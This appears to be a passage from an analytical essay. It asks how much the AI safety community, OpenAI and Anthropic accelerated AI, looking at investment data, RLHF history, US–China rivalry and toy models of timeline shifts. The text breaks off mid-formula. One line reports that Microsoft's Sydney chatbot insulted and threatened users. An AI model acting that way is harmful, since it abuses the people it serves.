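Anthropic had also built a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had feared a release would "kick off an arms race", and that waiting had been "very commercially expensive" (Tech Newsday, *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, 2026). Hindsight may have influenced his account, but Anthropic had published its outline in March 2023, before anyone knew how large the market would become.

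Accusers can use the episode to argue that restraint was possible. Anthropic was a young company that needed investors, yet it kept a marketable product to itself for most of a year. On this argument, OpenAI could have done the same, and it did not have to accept that someone would have released such a product anyway.

Defenders can point out that the restraint caused little delay, since OpenAI released ChatGPT that November anyway. According to NDTV, Anthropic then launched Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and what the public could already use had narrowed.

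But OpenAI, which released its chatbot first, has also been accused of accelerating AI. Claude is good evidence that Anthropic did not cause the chatbot boom, but poor evidence that the boom would have come without the safety community, whose members had helped to found or staff both companies. The two companies also may not have acted independently. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives had told employees in November 2022 to get a chatbot ready quickly, partly because they worried that competitors would release one first. A participant in a LessWrong discussion suspected that OpenAI employees had heard about Claude and that ChatGPT came about because somebody had seen a demonstration of it, but gave this theory only about a 30% chance. Nobody in the discussion produced evidence for it. If the theory is correct, building Claude put pressure on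 OpenAI even though Anthropic kept it private.

### Spending from 2018 to 2026

The table compares two measures, in billions of dollars. The first is capital spending (on buildings and equipment) by Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta. These figures come from the companies' accounts, are rounded to the nearest $5 billion and exclude equipment they leased. The second is Nvidia's revenue from data centers. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so the row for 2018 shows the year that ended in January 2019.

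| Year | Capital spending, four companies | If the 2018–2022 trend had continued | Nvidia data-center revenue | If the 2018–2022 trend had continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 65 | | 2.9 | |
| 2019 | 70 | | 3.0 | |
| 2020 | 95 | | 6.7 | |
| 2021 | 125 | | 10.6 | |
| 2022 | 150 | | 15.0 | |
| 2023 | 150 | 185 | 47.5 | 23 |
| 2024 | 230 | 230 | 115 | 34 |
| 2025 | 375 | 280 | 194 | 51 |
| 2026 | about 725 (planned) | 345 | 89 in the quarter to July | 76 for the whole year |

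The 2026 figure is Tom's Hardware's total of the four companies' spending plans after their first-quarter results. It includes leased equipment, so it is not quite comparable with the rest of the column. Counted the same way, they spent about $410 billion in 2025.

The trend columns assume that spending kept growing at its average rate from 2018 to 2022. For the four companies this was

(150 ÷ 65)^(1/4) ≈ 1.23

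or 23% a year, and for Nvidia it was about 50% a year. The extrapolation for 2025 is therefore 150 × 1.23³ ≈ 280 for the companies and 15 × 1.5³ ≈ 51 for Nvidia.

Total capital spending did not rise in the year after ChatGPT, and only returned to its old trend in 2024. This was partly due to Amazon, whose spending more than quadrupled between 2018 and 2021, largely because it was building warehouses and a delivery network. It cut back in 2023. The other three companies' spending grew by only 13% a year from 2018 to 2022. On that trend they would have spent about $130 billion in 2025, but they spent about $245 billion.

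Nvidia's revenue rose above its earlier trend much sooner. It was already twice the extrapolated figure in 2023 and nearly four times in 2025. So in the first year of the boom, companies mostly shifted money from other things to AI chips, and after that they spent more overall.

Nvidia's revenue exceeded the trend by about $25 billion in 2023, $81 billion in 2024 and $143 billion in 2025. These gaps are the most that anyone could reasonably credit to ChatGPT, because they include the effect of everything else that happened after 2022. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and was far better than the model behind ChatGPT. Companies later began earning significant revenue from AI that writes code, and Nvidia's newer chips gave buyers more computing power per dollar. All of this would have attracted some spending even without ChatGPT. Some other company would also have released a popular chatbot eventually,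 so part of the gap is spending that ChatGPT only made happen sooner.

The gap is an upper limit only if spending would otherwise have grown at least as fast as before, which isn't certain. Interest rates were rising in 2022, technology shares were falling, and Meta's investors had just objected to its AI budget. If growth had been about to slow, the effect could be larger than the gap. The gap also depends on how Mellanox is counted. Nvidia bought the networking equipment maker in 2020, which raised its data-center revenue without raising its AI chip sales. Counting Mellanox's sales from the start lowers the earlier growth rate to around 40% a year and widens the gap.

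Suppose instead that ChatGPT brought the boom forward by one quarter, so that without it Nvidia's sales would have followed the same course three months later. Its data-center revenue would then have been about $33 billion instead of $47.5 billion in 2023, and about $98 billion instead of $115 billion in 2024. The delay would have reduced revenue by about $15 billion in the first year and $17 billion in the second, far less than the gap between Nvidia's actual sales and the old trend.

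### The dispute over ten billion dollars

Oliver Habryka, whose office messages contain the best-known statement of the accusation, argued about this with Paul Christiano in early 2023. Christiano, the researcher who pointed out that the transformer had come from ordinary language research, had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021. He published a defense of that work, and Habryka replied in the comments.

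Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI by raising OpenAI's value and setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He credited at least half of this effect to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano at first thought the figure totally unreasonable. He argued that many other things had also influenced investment, including OpenAI's existence, the discovery that transformers worked so well, decisions by Google's leaders and Microsoft's willingness to invest. Giving each of them credit on this scale would add up to far more than the total investment.

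Habryka replied that total AI investment in 2023 was roughly $200 billion to $500 billion, and supposed that it could easily have been 50% higher or lower, depending on the market and on new products. If half of that variation came from products, they accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT needed to account for only 8% to 20% of that to have added $10 billion. Christiano had not realized that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly. He said he could probably agree that ChatGPT had raised it by $10 billion, which was 2% to 5% of Habryka's total.

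They still disagreed about what this meant for when AGI would arrive. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks, mainly because the models were already much better than people realized. He thought this gap "was going to get closed sooner or later", probably by the time GPT-4 came out. Habryka thought that a larger share of the new money would go to companies aiming directly at AGI, and that there was some chance of a much worse race. He guessed a delay of eight to 16 weeks. Christiano also suggested asking how many dollars ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long, which is a better question than how many dollars it had created.

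Later figures support Habryka on the amount of money. Nvidia's sales alone exceeded the trend by $25 billion in 2023, well above $10 billion, and a single quarter's delay would have produced a $10 billion effect. But his figure for total investment was probably too high. The four companies' total capital spending in 2023 was about $150 billion, and much of it had nothing to do with AI. Another commenter had already objected that if four big companies spent $50 billion each, every one of them would have to hire about 55,000 people. Christiano based his 2% to 5% on Habryka's total, so with a smaller total, the same $10 billion would be a larger share and would imply a somewhat longer speed-up. For comparison, $10 billion is about a fifth of Nvidia's data-center revenue.

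Later spending also supports Christiano's view that the gap was large. Companies kept raising their spending for years after ChatGPT stopped being a novelty, so they were probably responding to better models and to revenue. Facts worth hundreds of billions of dollars were unlikely to stay unnoticed for long. But if the gap was that large, noticing it a month sooner was worth billions, and Christiano's guess that this month would matter little depends on how much AI research the money bought. The spending figures alone don't show this, because converting dollars into months of progress requires a separate estimate.

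Timing is another problem for Habryka's account of the arms race. Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI in January 2023, which news reports put at $10 billion, but the companies had reportedly been in advanced talks the previous October, so the deal that most alarmed Google was probably under way before ChatGPT's public release.

### Would someone else have used human feedback?

Habryka denied that RLHF was overdetermined. He pointed out that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab to set up its own RLHF system, and its staff came largely from OpenAI. Christiano answered that RLHF would certainly have come eventually, and that safety researchers had simply done it before it mattered commercially. He thought OpenAI would have got similar results without reinforcement learning by training on good examples of conversation, and that ChatGPT succeeded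 mainly because it was free, easy to use and talked directly with ordinary people.

DeepMind is a partial counterexample to Habryka's claim. In September 2022 it described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, and in January 2023 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the company might release a test version that year. But one of Sparrow's senior researchers, Geoffrey Irving, had led a team working on RLHF for language models at OpenAI. Sparrow therefore shows that a second company was close behind OpenAI, but not that DeepMind arrived at the method independently.

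Other groups had also worked independently on related methods. In 2008, researchers at the University of Texas trained programs on human approval and disapproval. In 2021, a Google team improved the model underlying LaMDA by training it, without RLHF, on instructions for dozens of language tasks. Companies with large models were thus already learning to make them follow requests.

The dispute depends mainly on how good the alternatives to RLHF were. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot codenamed Sydney to its Bing search engine, and the chatbot insulted and threatened some users. Habryka considered Sydney commercially useless and took it as evidence for his side, because an outside researcher had inferred that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since LaMDA was not trained with RLHF and did not show the same repetitiveness.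 Nobody in the exchange knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so it was weak evidence either way.

In May 2023 Meta researchers ran a more direct test of whether a good chatbot needs RLHF. They made LIMA by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. In 65% of comparisons, people judged its answers as good as or better than those of an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, although they preferred GPT-4's answers more often than not. This supports Christiano's view that companies could have built an attractive chatbot without RLHF. It is less informative about Habryka's worry, which was keeping a chatbot from embarrassing its owner when millions of people try to provoke it.

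Christiano and Habryka also argued about John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI built ChatGPT. Christiano thought Schulman wanted to make useful things and would obviously have done this or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stopped if somebody had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. In 2024 Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment. This shows that Habryka was right about Schulman's interests, but not that an argument would have stopped him.

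Overall, the evidence supports Christiano's view of RLHF itself. OpenAI's safety researchers developed it for language models earlier than others would have, but several companies had substitutes within reach once they had a strong enough model. Christiano thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was that they had helped train large language models, not that they had developed RLHF.

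### Anthropic and the number of competitors

In another 2023 exchange, a critic of careful laboratories argued that Anthropic had sped up the race just by entering it. The critic said that hardly any company came close to OpenAI's public products, so one more competitor mattered more than defenders often assume. Google, in the critic's view, had not been a serious competitor for the previous seven months, and without Anthropic, OpenAI could have added to ChatGPT and then GPT-4 more slowly. In May 2023, for example, Anthropic had upgraded Claude to read about 75,000 words at once, far more than GPT-4 could, and the critic expected OpenAI to respond with something impressive. The critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought AGI three to five months closer, mainly by causing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier.

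The person defending careful laboratories objected that releasing a product some months early does not bring advanced AI forward by as many months. Research continues whether or not the public can use the latest model, and the companies that mattered most already had enough money to work at nearly full speed between ChatGPT and GPT-4. An earlier release also alerts governments sooner, which could slow AI progress later. The critic believed the effects would compound, because an early release attracts talent, investment and chips that speed up the next model.

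The defender's argument is stronger than the critic's for GPT-4, because OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released and before Anthropic had sold anything. OpenAI spent the following months testing the model. Competition from Anthropic might have changed the release date by a few months, but it could not have changed when OpenAI finished training it. The critic's claim is more plausible for later models, which OpenAI planned knowing it had a rival.

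The argument also depends on when it is made. A later LessWrong discussion, *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, answers "at least a little", though not that much. Many more AI companies existed by then, but few were at the frontier, so competition from Anthropic still pushed OpenAI to release products less carefully than it might have otherwise. Even a company that ignores catastrophic risk has reasons to delay a release, such as bugs and security holes, but a rival makes it more willing to ignore those too.

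Other start-ups might have taken Anthropic's place. Suleyman had co-founded Inflection in early 2022, and Musk started xAI in 2023. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of whether these two were real alternatives, one participant suggested that they had only started because Anthropic's split from OpenAI had intensified the race. Another thought they would have started anyway once ChatGPT came out. That can't be true of Inflection, which was founded before ChatGPT. It is more convincing for xAI, because by 2023 investors already believed that chatbots could make money. But OpenAI had convinced them, so xAI is evidence of how replaceable Anthropic was after ChatGPT, and provides little evidence of how replaceable OpenAI was before it.

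## Competition between states

People who make this defense argue that rivalry between states, above all the United States and China, would keep driving AI progress even if companies lost interest. A government that expects a rival to gain a military advantage has more to lose by waiting than a company that skips a technology it doubts will be profitable and misses some sales.

### How competition forces adoption

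The political scientist Allan Dafoe described the mechanism in a 2015 paper and again in a February 2025 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. People can ignore a new technology, he argues, until one group uses it to gain an advantage. That group becomes richer or better armed, and the others have to copy it or lose resources to it, even if they would rather do neither. Historians who reject technological determinism often say that a technology only opens a door. Dafoe replies that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

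His main example is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and the Japanese eventually lost the technology. Historians disagree about how completely Japan gave up guns. The policy lasted about 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and cannon, demanded trade and promised to come back with more ships. Within 15 years the regime had fallen, and the new government began learning Western industry as fast as it could.

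The mechanism works only if the technology gives a real advantage, at least one group adopts it, and that group can threaten those who do not. Dafoe's interviewer suggested that Japan held out for so long because the sea protected it. Dafoe finds the pattern over long periods and large populations, and thinks individual decisions look much freer up close. He accepts that military competition has weakened in modern times, although politicians still respond strongly to claims that an adversary is getting ahead. They can feel the pressure without losing a war, because they try to anticipate the consequences of falling behind.

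AGI would probably meet these conditions. But the mechanism takes effect only once somebody has the technology, so it does not determine when the first adopter will appear. Japan stayed out of the competition for two centuries even though the technology was in use abroad. The theory therefore supports the claim that advanced AI would have come eventually much better than the claim that it would have come at about the same date.

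Dafoe thinks the breakthroughs in neural networks had to wait for chips that made computation cheap, and could not have come much later because any doctoral student could then have stumbled on them. Even so, he guessed that with no investment in AI safety, methods such as RLHF might have arrived two years later. He now works at Google DeepMind, which gives him an interest in the question, but he published the theory years before he joined. He says he went there partly because the ideas and character of a few people matter a great deal at pivotal moments, which suggests he thinks the laboratories' choices make a difference.

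### AlphaGo and the Chinese plan

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one in Seoul. Two days after the last game, South Korea's government announced about 1 trillion won (roughly $860 million) in funding for AI over five years, and President Park Geun-hye spoke of an "AlphaGo shock". In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, by three games to none in Wuzhen, China.

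China's response took longer and was more ambitious. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and be the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. It also set a 2030 target for the size of the core AI industry of more than 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion.

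Several people familiar with Chinese policy have linked the plan to AlphaGo. Paul Mozur reported in The New York Times that month that two professors who had advised the government thought Lee's defeat had deeply affected Chinese leaders. One of the professors compared it to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. The investor Kai-Fu Lee made the same comparison in *AI Superpowers* (2018). Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military, wrote in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that the match had also impressed senior officers.

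But Chinese leaders had already taken an interest in chips and AI. In 2014 the government set up a semiconductor fund that raised about 139 billion yuan, or $22 billion. In March 2015 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, asked for a state-backed AI project called China Brain, and that July the State Council named AI among 11 priorities in its plan for the internet. Government departments issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, two months after the match in Seoul, so they had probably started it before the match. In October 2016 the Obama administration published a national AI research strategy, which gave Beijing another reason to produce one.

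China would very likely have had a national AI plan without AlphaGo, but perhaps a year or two later and with less attention from top leaders. Nobody has measured the difference. To the extent that AlphaGo did bring the plan forward, defenders can't count the plan as independent of the accused laboratories, because DeepMind, one of them, built AlphaGo. Another company might eventually have built a program with the same effect. Facebook was working on one, but it was still well below professional strength when DeepMind announced its first win over a professional in January 2016.

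The State Council's plan emphasized areas such as swarm intelligence (many people or machines solving a problem together), autonomous systems and the combination of human and machine intelligence. It also did not direct researchers toward large language models. A government could take AI very seriously in 2017 without betting on these models the way OpenAI did two years later.

### Who paid for the largest models before 2022

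Governments paid for very little of the most advanced AI, which suggests that state rivalry wasn't driving it. Private organizations developed every model that set the size record from GPT to GPT-3. Ben Cottier's study of the models that matched GPT-3 includes seven that finished training by the end of 2021. Counting GPT-3, private companies developed six of the eight. Baidu built another, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, with a state-backed laboratory, and Inspur, a Chinese computer maker partly owned by the government of Shandong province, built the last. France let BLOOM's developers use a public supercomputer, but they trained the model in 2022, after the others.

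The US government had the computing hardware to train a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. In June 2018 the Department of Energy opened Summit, a supercomputer in Tennessee with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips, nearly three times the 10,000 chips of the same type that Microsoft later provided to OpenAI. Scientists used Summit for many purposes, including simulations and some large neural networks, but nobody used it to build a model like GPT-3. Training such a model on Summit would have required a lot of engineering work, as it did on Microsoft's machine.

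The US and Chinese governments could each have paid for several models like GPT-3 in 2019, but neither chose to. DARPA announced in September 2018 that it would spend more than $2 billion on AI over several years, and GPT-3's estimated cost of $49 million was about 2.5% of that. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated that the Chinese government spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018.

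Governments had contributed less directly. They had funded much of the university research behind neural networks, and Chinese police forces bought enough facial recognition software to help several AI companies grow. But this money did not produce the move to very large language models. State rivalry is the weakest of the four causes at explaining why frontier AI advanced so fast before 2022. One step of the defense requires each cause to be sufficient alone, and state rivalry was not.

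A defender could answer that governments had no need to pay while companies were doing the work, and would have stepped in if progress had been slow. This is possible, but there is little sign that officials were watching for slow progress. A commission that advises the US Congress on China did not recommend a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI until November 2024, more than four years after GPT-3's release.

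### Chinese models and American examples

Chinese developers built many of their early large models in response to OpenAI's. In December 2020 researchers at Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a laboratory backed by the city and national governments, described a Chinese language model with 2.6 billion parameters. They began their paper by discussing GPT-3, which they said was hard to use in Chinese because OpenAI had trained it mostly on English text and had not released it. In June 2021 BAAI announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, exactly ten times as many as GPT-3. Wu Dao 2.0 was a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each input, so the comparison overstates its scale. Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, and dozens of Chinese companies followed.

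Some Chinese AI work did not depend on OpenAI. Baidu had found its own scaling laws, and it started its ERNIE models in 2019 after Google published BERT. Without OpenAI, Chinese companies would therefore still have had language models, though probably smaller ones.

DeepSeek is a better candidate for a developer that would have gone ahead anyway. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had reportedly bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by 2021, before ChatGPT. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, which did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and coding tests. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and Donald Trump called DeepSeek a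 "wake-up call" for American industry.

OpenAI had shown o1 to the public only four months before R1. It had kept the training method secret, so DeepSeek had to work one out largely for itself, but DeepSeek knew from o1 that some such method worked. Epoch AI has estimated that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Like the lags behind GPT-3, this lag understates how long Chinese developers would have taken with nobody to follow.

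DeepSeek was also privately funded. Its success made AI more urgent for both governments, but it does not show that the Chinese state had been driving frontier AI development.

### Export controls

On October 7, 2022, 54 days before ChatGPT came out, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them. American officials had therefore already decided that advanced AI mattered to national security, which is good evidence that by 2022 the rivalry between the two countries had causes other than ChatGPT.

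The safety community had some connection to the chip controls through CSET, which opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. In April 2020 two of its staff, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, argued for controls on chipmaking equipment that would keep China dependent on imported chips. Khan and CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, later worked in the Biden White House. Washington had many other reasons to restrict chip sales and had already cut off the Chinese company Huawei, so the community probably influenced the design and timing of the controls more than whether there would be any.

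The export controls also complicate the idea that rivalry always speeds AI up. They are meant to slow a competitor down and have had some success. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But the controls also gave China a stronger reason to make its own chips, and in May 2024 it set up a third semiconductor fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The net effect on the date of AGI is unclear, since the leading laboratories are American and the controls don't restrain them.

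In November 2026 the Trump administration extended the controls to rented computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit of 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Exporters also need licenses for certain sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

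The rule could have a large effect. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centers by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but on November 24 it extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium and other minerals used in chips to the United States.

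### Racing and talking since 2025

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which proposed more than 90 measures, including removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centers, selling American AI to allies and enforcing the chip controls more strictly. That summer the Defense Department also gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together the contracts were worth at most $800 million, about 0.2% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent on equipment and buildings that year. Despite the rivalry, the American government helped companies mainly by removing obstacles and choosing not to slow them down.

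Rivalry between states brings AI forward, even if it funds none of the work, if fear of China stops governments from imposing a delay they would otherwise have imposed. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted the United States to keep its lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

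At the same September meeting in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents and to start what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release.

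Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the new chip rule. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that American laboratories needed to stay ahead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. China's account of the meeting covered keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how it would enforce the new understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

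None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. They are consistent with Dafoe's mechanism, in which rivals can agree on rules under which neither loses an advantage.

### The race as an argument

The accused laboratories have themselves encouraged governments to think of AI as a race. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in The Washington Post in July 2024 that either the United States and its allies or authoritarian states would shape the future of AI. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic used DeepSeek's success to argue for stricter export controls on chips, so that democracies would keep their lead. In March 2025 OpenAI told the Trump administration that America could lose the race if courts stopped its companies from training on copyrighted text, an issue in which OpenAI had a large financial interest.

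Some of the most influential writing about the race also came from people close to the safety community. Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, after working on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI and, before that, for a fund run by effective altruists. He predicted that the US government would take over AGI development and argued that the United States had to build AGI before China did.

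Altman and Amodei could be right about China and still have strengthened the rivalry they described. China's ambitions in chips and AI predate their essays, as do American export controls. But the laboratories more clearly contributed to the idea that the race is about AGI in particular. They had been pursuing AGI for years before the congressional commission on China proposed a Manhattan Project for it, and it is hard to imagine the commission doing so if nobody had built GPT-4.

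### Technologies that states gave up

States sometimes forgo a weapon that a rival might adopt. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries could have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. Many other countries could have built them but relied on allies or treaties instead, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had. This weakens the lesson that Barnett and colleagues draw from the failure to abolish nuclear weapons, because governments greatly slowed their spread.

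Richard Nixon ended the American program for offensive biological weapons in 1969, and most countries later signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union signed it too, then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. This is an alarming precedent for any agreement between the United States and China, because outsiders could not prove the cheating for many years. But the United States did not lose ground by keeping its promise, because germ weapons were unpredictable and added little to the power of a country that already had nuclear ones. Dafoe's first condition therefore did not hold.

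Whether competition forces states to develop AI depends on the kind of AI. A state that could direct a very capable system would gain a lot from it, and no rival could safely ignore that. A system that its own makers cannot control might be as unattractive to generals as anthrax was, but only if they recognize the problem before they deploy it, and competition gives them a reason to deploy early.

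## How far an early push moves the date

Without the safety community, the other causes would probably still have produced advanced AI, but later. For a model the size of GPT-3, the delay looks like a year or somewhat more. Critics worry more about a dangerous system that nobody has built yet, and a push that put progress a year ahead in 2020 may not keep it a year ahead in 2030. The lead might stay the same, grow as one advance helps bring about the next, or shrink as slower developers catch up.

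A simple model can illustrate what each outcome requires, but I invented most of its numbers, and it treats AI capability as a single quantity, which no real test measures.

### A push under steady growth

Suppose that capability doubles every eight months, and that a researcher makes a discovery that raises it by 10% overnight. The time saved is the time the field would have needed to gain the same 10% in the ordinary way:

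8 × log₂(1.1) ≈ 1.1 months

Here log₂(1.1), about 0.14, is the number of doublings in a 10% gain. The table compares a world with the discovery to a world without it, starting from a capability of 100.

| Months after the discovery | Without it | With it | Difference in capability | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 | 10 | 1.1 months |
| 24 | 800 | 880 | 80 | 1.1 months |
| 48 | 6,400 | 7,040 | 640 | 1.1 months |

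The difference in capability grows 64-fold in four years, but the lead in time stays the same. Capability grows at the same percentage rate in both worlds, so the slower one always reaches the faster one's current level 1.1 months later.

Separate contributions add up. Ten discoveries that each raise capability by 10% together multiply it by about 2.6, so every later level arrives 11 months earlier. Someone who dismisses their own contribution because it saves only a month should therefore ask how many other people are dismissing theirs for the same reason.

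### The argument over compounding

In its 2023 post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture argued against the idea that advancing AI does little harm if others would soon have done the same work. It claimed that moving an exponential curve up "even a little, early on" can have large consequences later. A graph in the post showed two rising curves, one slightly above the other at first, with the upper one reaching a "lethal" AGI much sooner.

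In a comment on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a critic pointed out that the "small" increase in the graph equaled a third to a half of all the progress remaining before catastrophe. He thought that to have an effect that large, somebody would have to do something like reach GPT-3's performance with GPT-2's compute. The critic was apparently Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, since the authors addressed him by name and he mentioned having worked there.

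He then wrote down the growth law that the authors seemed to have in mind:

dC/dt = kC

If capability, C, grows at a rate proportional to its current level, one commenter argued, there is nothing to gain by thinking about compounding. An early push shortens the wait by however long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress. Another commenter made the same point, arguing that if a jump brings AGI in 10 years instead of 15, it was worth five years of progress when it happened, so it was never small.

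The authors replied that they had copied the graph from a whiteboard sketch and meant it only as a reminder that effects compound. They gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which grows at 20% a year to about $12 billion after ten years. But if total investment was otherwise $100 billion and also grew at 20%, the total after ten years is $632 billion instead of $619 billion. The discovery puts investment 1.3 months ahead at the start, and the lead is the same ten years later.

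Shah was right about the model in dispute, and his result also covers more than exponential growth. If the speed of progress depends only on how far AI has already come, a jump skips part of the path AI would have followed anyway and saves exactly the time that part would have taken. This holds whether progress speeds up because AI helps with research or slows down because researchers are running out of ideas.

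One commenter suggested that small gains might compound under hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. An early 10% gain would then save more months than a late one, because the field takes longer to grow 10% early on, but the number of months saved wouldn't increase afterward.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much ordinary safety research speeds up AI progress. In the same discussion, Christiano supposed that 1% to 10% of AI researchers work on existential safety, and that if they ignore side effects, they advance capabilities about a tenth as much as if they were trying to. They would then supply 0.1% to 1% of the field's progress, so each year's progress would come at most about four days sooner. But he noted that many people in the safety community thought good alignment work advanced capabilities ten times as much as direct work on them.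 At that rate, even if only 1% of researchers worked on safety, they would supply a tenth of all progress, and each year's progress would come more than a month sooner. Neither estimate covers founding a laboratory or scaling up a model, which are larger steps.

### When a push attracts money

Conjecture's worry is more convincing if an early push changes how much people invest. Suppose that each month gained attracts money that gains a further fraction of a month, *f*, and that this extra progress attracts money in turn. If the original push gained *m* months, the total is

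m + fm + f²m + … = m / (1 − f)

The 1.1 months become about 1.4 with *f* = 0.2, 2.2 with *f* = 0.5, and 5.5 with *f* = 0.8. If *f* were 1 or more, the sum would have no limit, and even a tiny push would bring AGI almost at once. So *f* must be below 1 on average, but modest changes in it make a large difference to the answer.

Only money that arrives earlier than it would have at the same level of capability belongs in *f*. Investors put more money into AI as it improves, with or without an early push, and the eight-month doubling already includes that response. Counting it in *f* as well would make *f* too high.

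UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. This feedback depends mostly on how capable AI is, so it would also happen in the slower world without the early push, once AI there reached the same level. If the feedback halved the doubling time from eight months to four, a 10% gain would save about two weeks instead of a month.

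Public demonstrations are better evidence of a high *f*. ChatGPT was not much more capable than models developers could already use, so it must have affected the date mostly through investment. Habryka's guess about total investment would allow for ChatGPT having added $10 billion to Nvidia's 2023 data-center sales. If it did, those sales were about 27% larger than without it. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so 27% more compute is about seven or eight weeks of growth. That is slightly below Habryka's range for the delay from withholding ChatGPT and well above Christiano's one to four weeks. It probably overstates that year's effect, because buyers used most of the chips for other things and progress also depends on ideas.

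Unpublished ideas should have a much lower *f*. Conjecture cited chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a language model to write out its reasoning step by step. It said that players of AI Dungeon, a text game built on OpenAI's models, knew the trick for a few years before it spread, and that this delay slowed progress drastically. A commenter replied that the trick caught on when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that the delay had almost no effect on when AGI would arrive, except by putting off investment. Both sides therefore agreed that the effect on investment was the main concern, although neither measured it.

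### When a late starter catches up

In the discussion of the Lightcone office messages, the commenter who had traced four causal steps from concern about alignment to demand for better hardware thought the safety community had changed when AGI research started much more than when it would reach AGI. They could imagine a world in which serious AGI research began ten years later, but expected that world to reach AGI less than four years after ours.

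Their reason was hardware overhang, meaning that chips would already have allowed much stronger AI than anyone had built. Gamers would still have paid for faster graphics cards, and as the cards improved, more people could have tried training large models. Once one of them succeeded, the rest of the field would have moved quickly through steps that took us years.

To put this in the model, suppose a world starts *L* years late but learns *s* times as fast. It gains s − 1 years on the other world every year, so it closes the gap in

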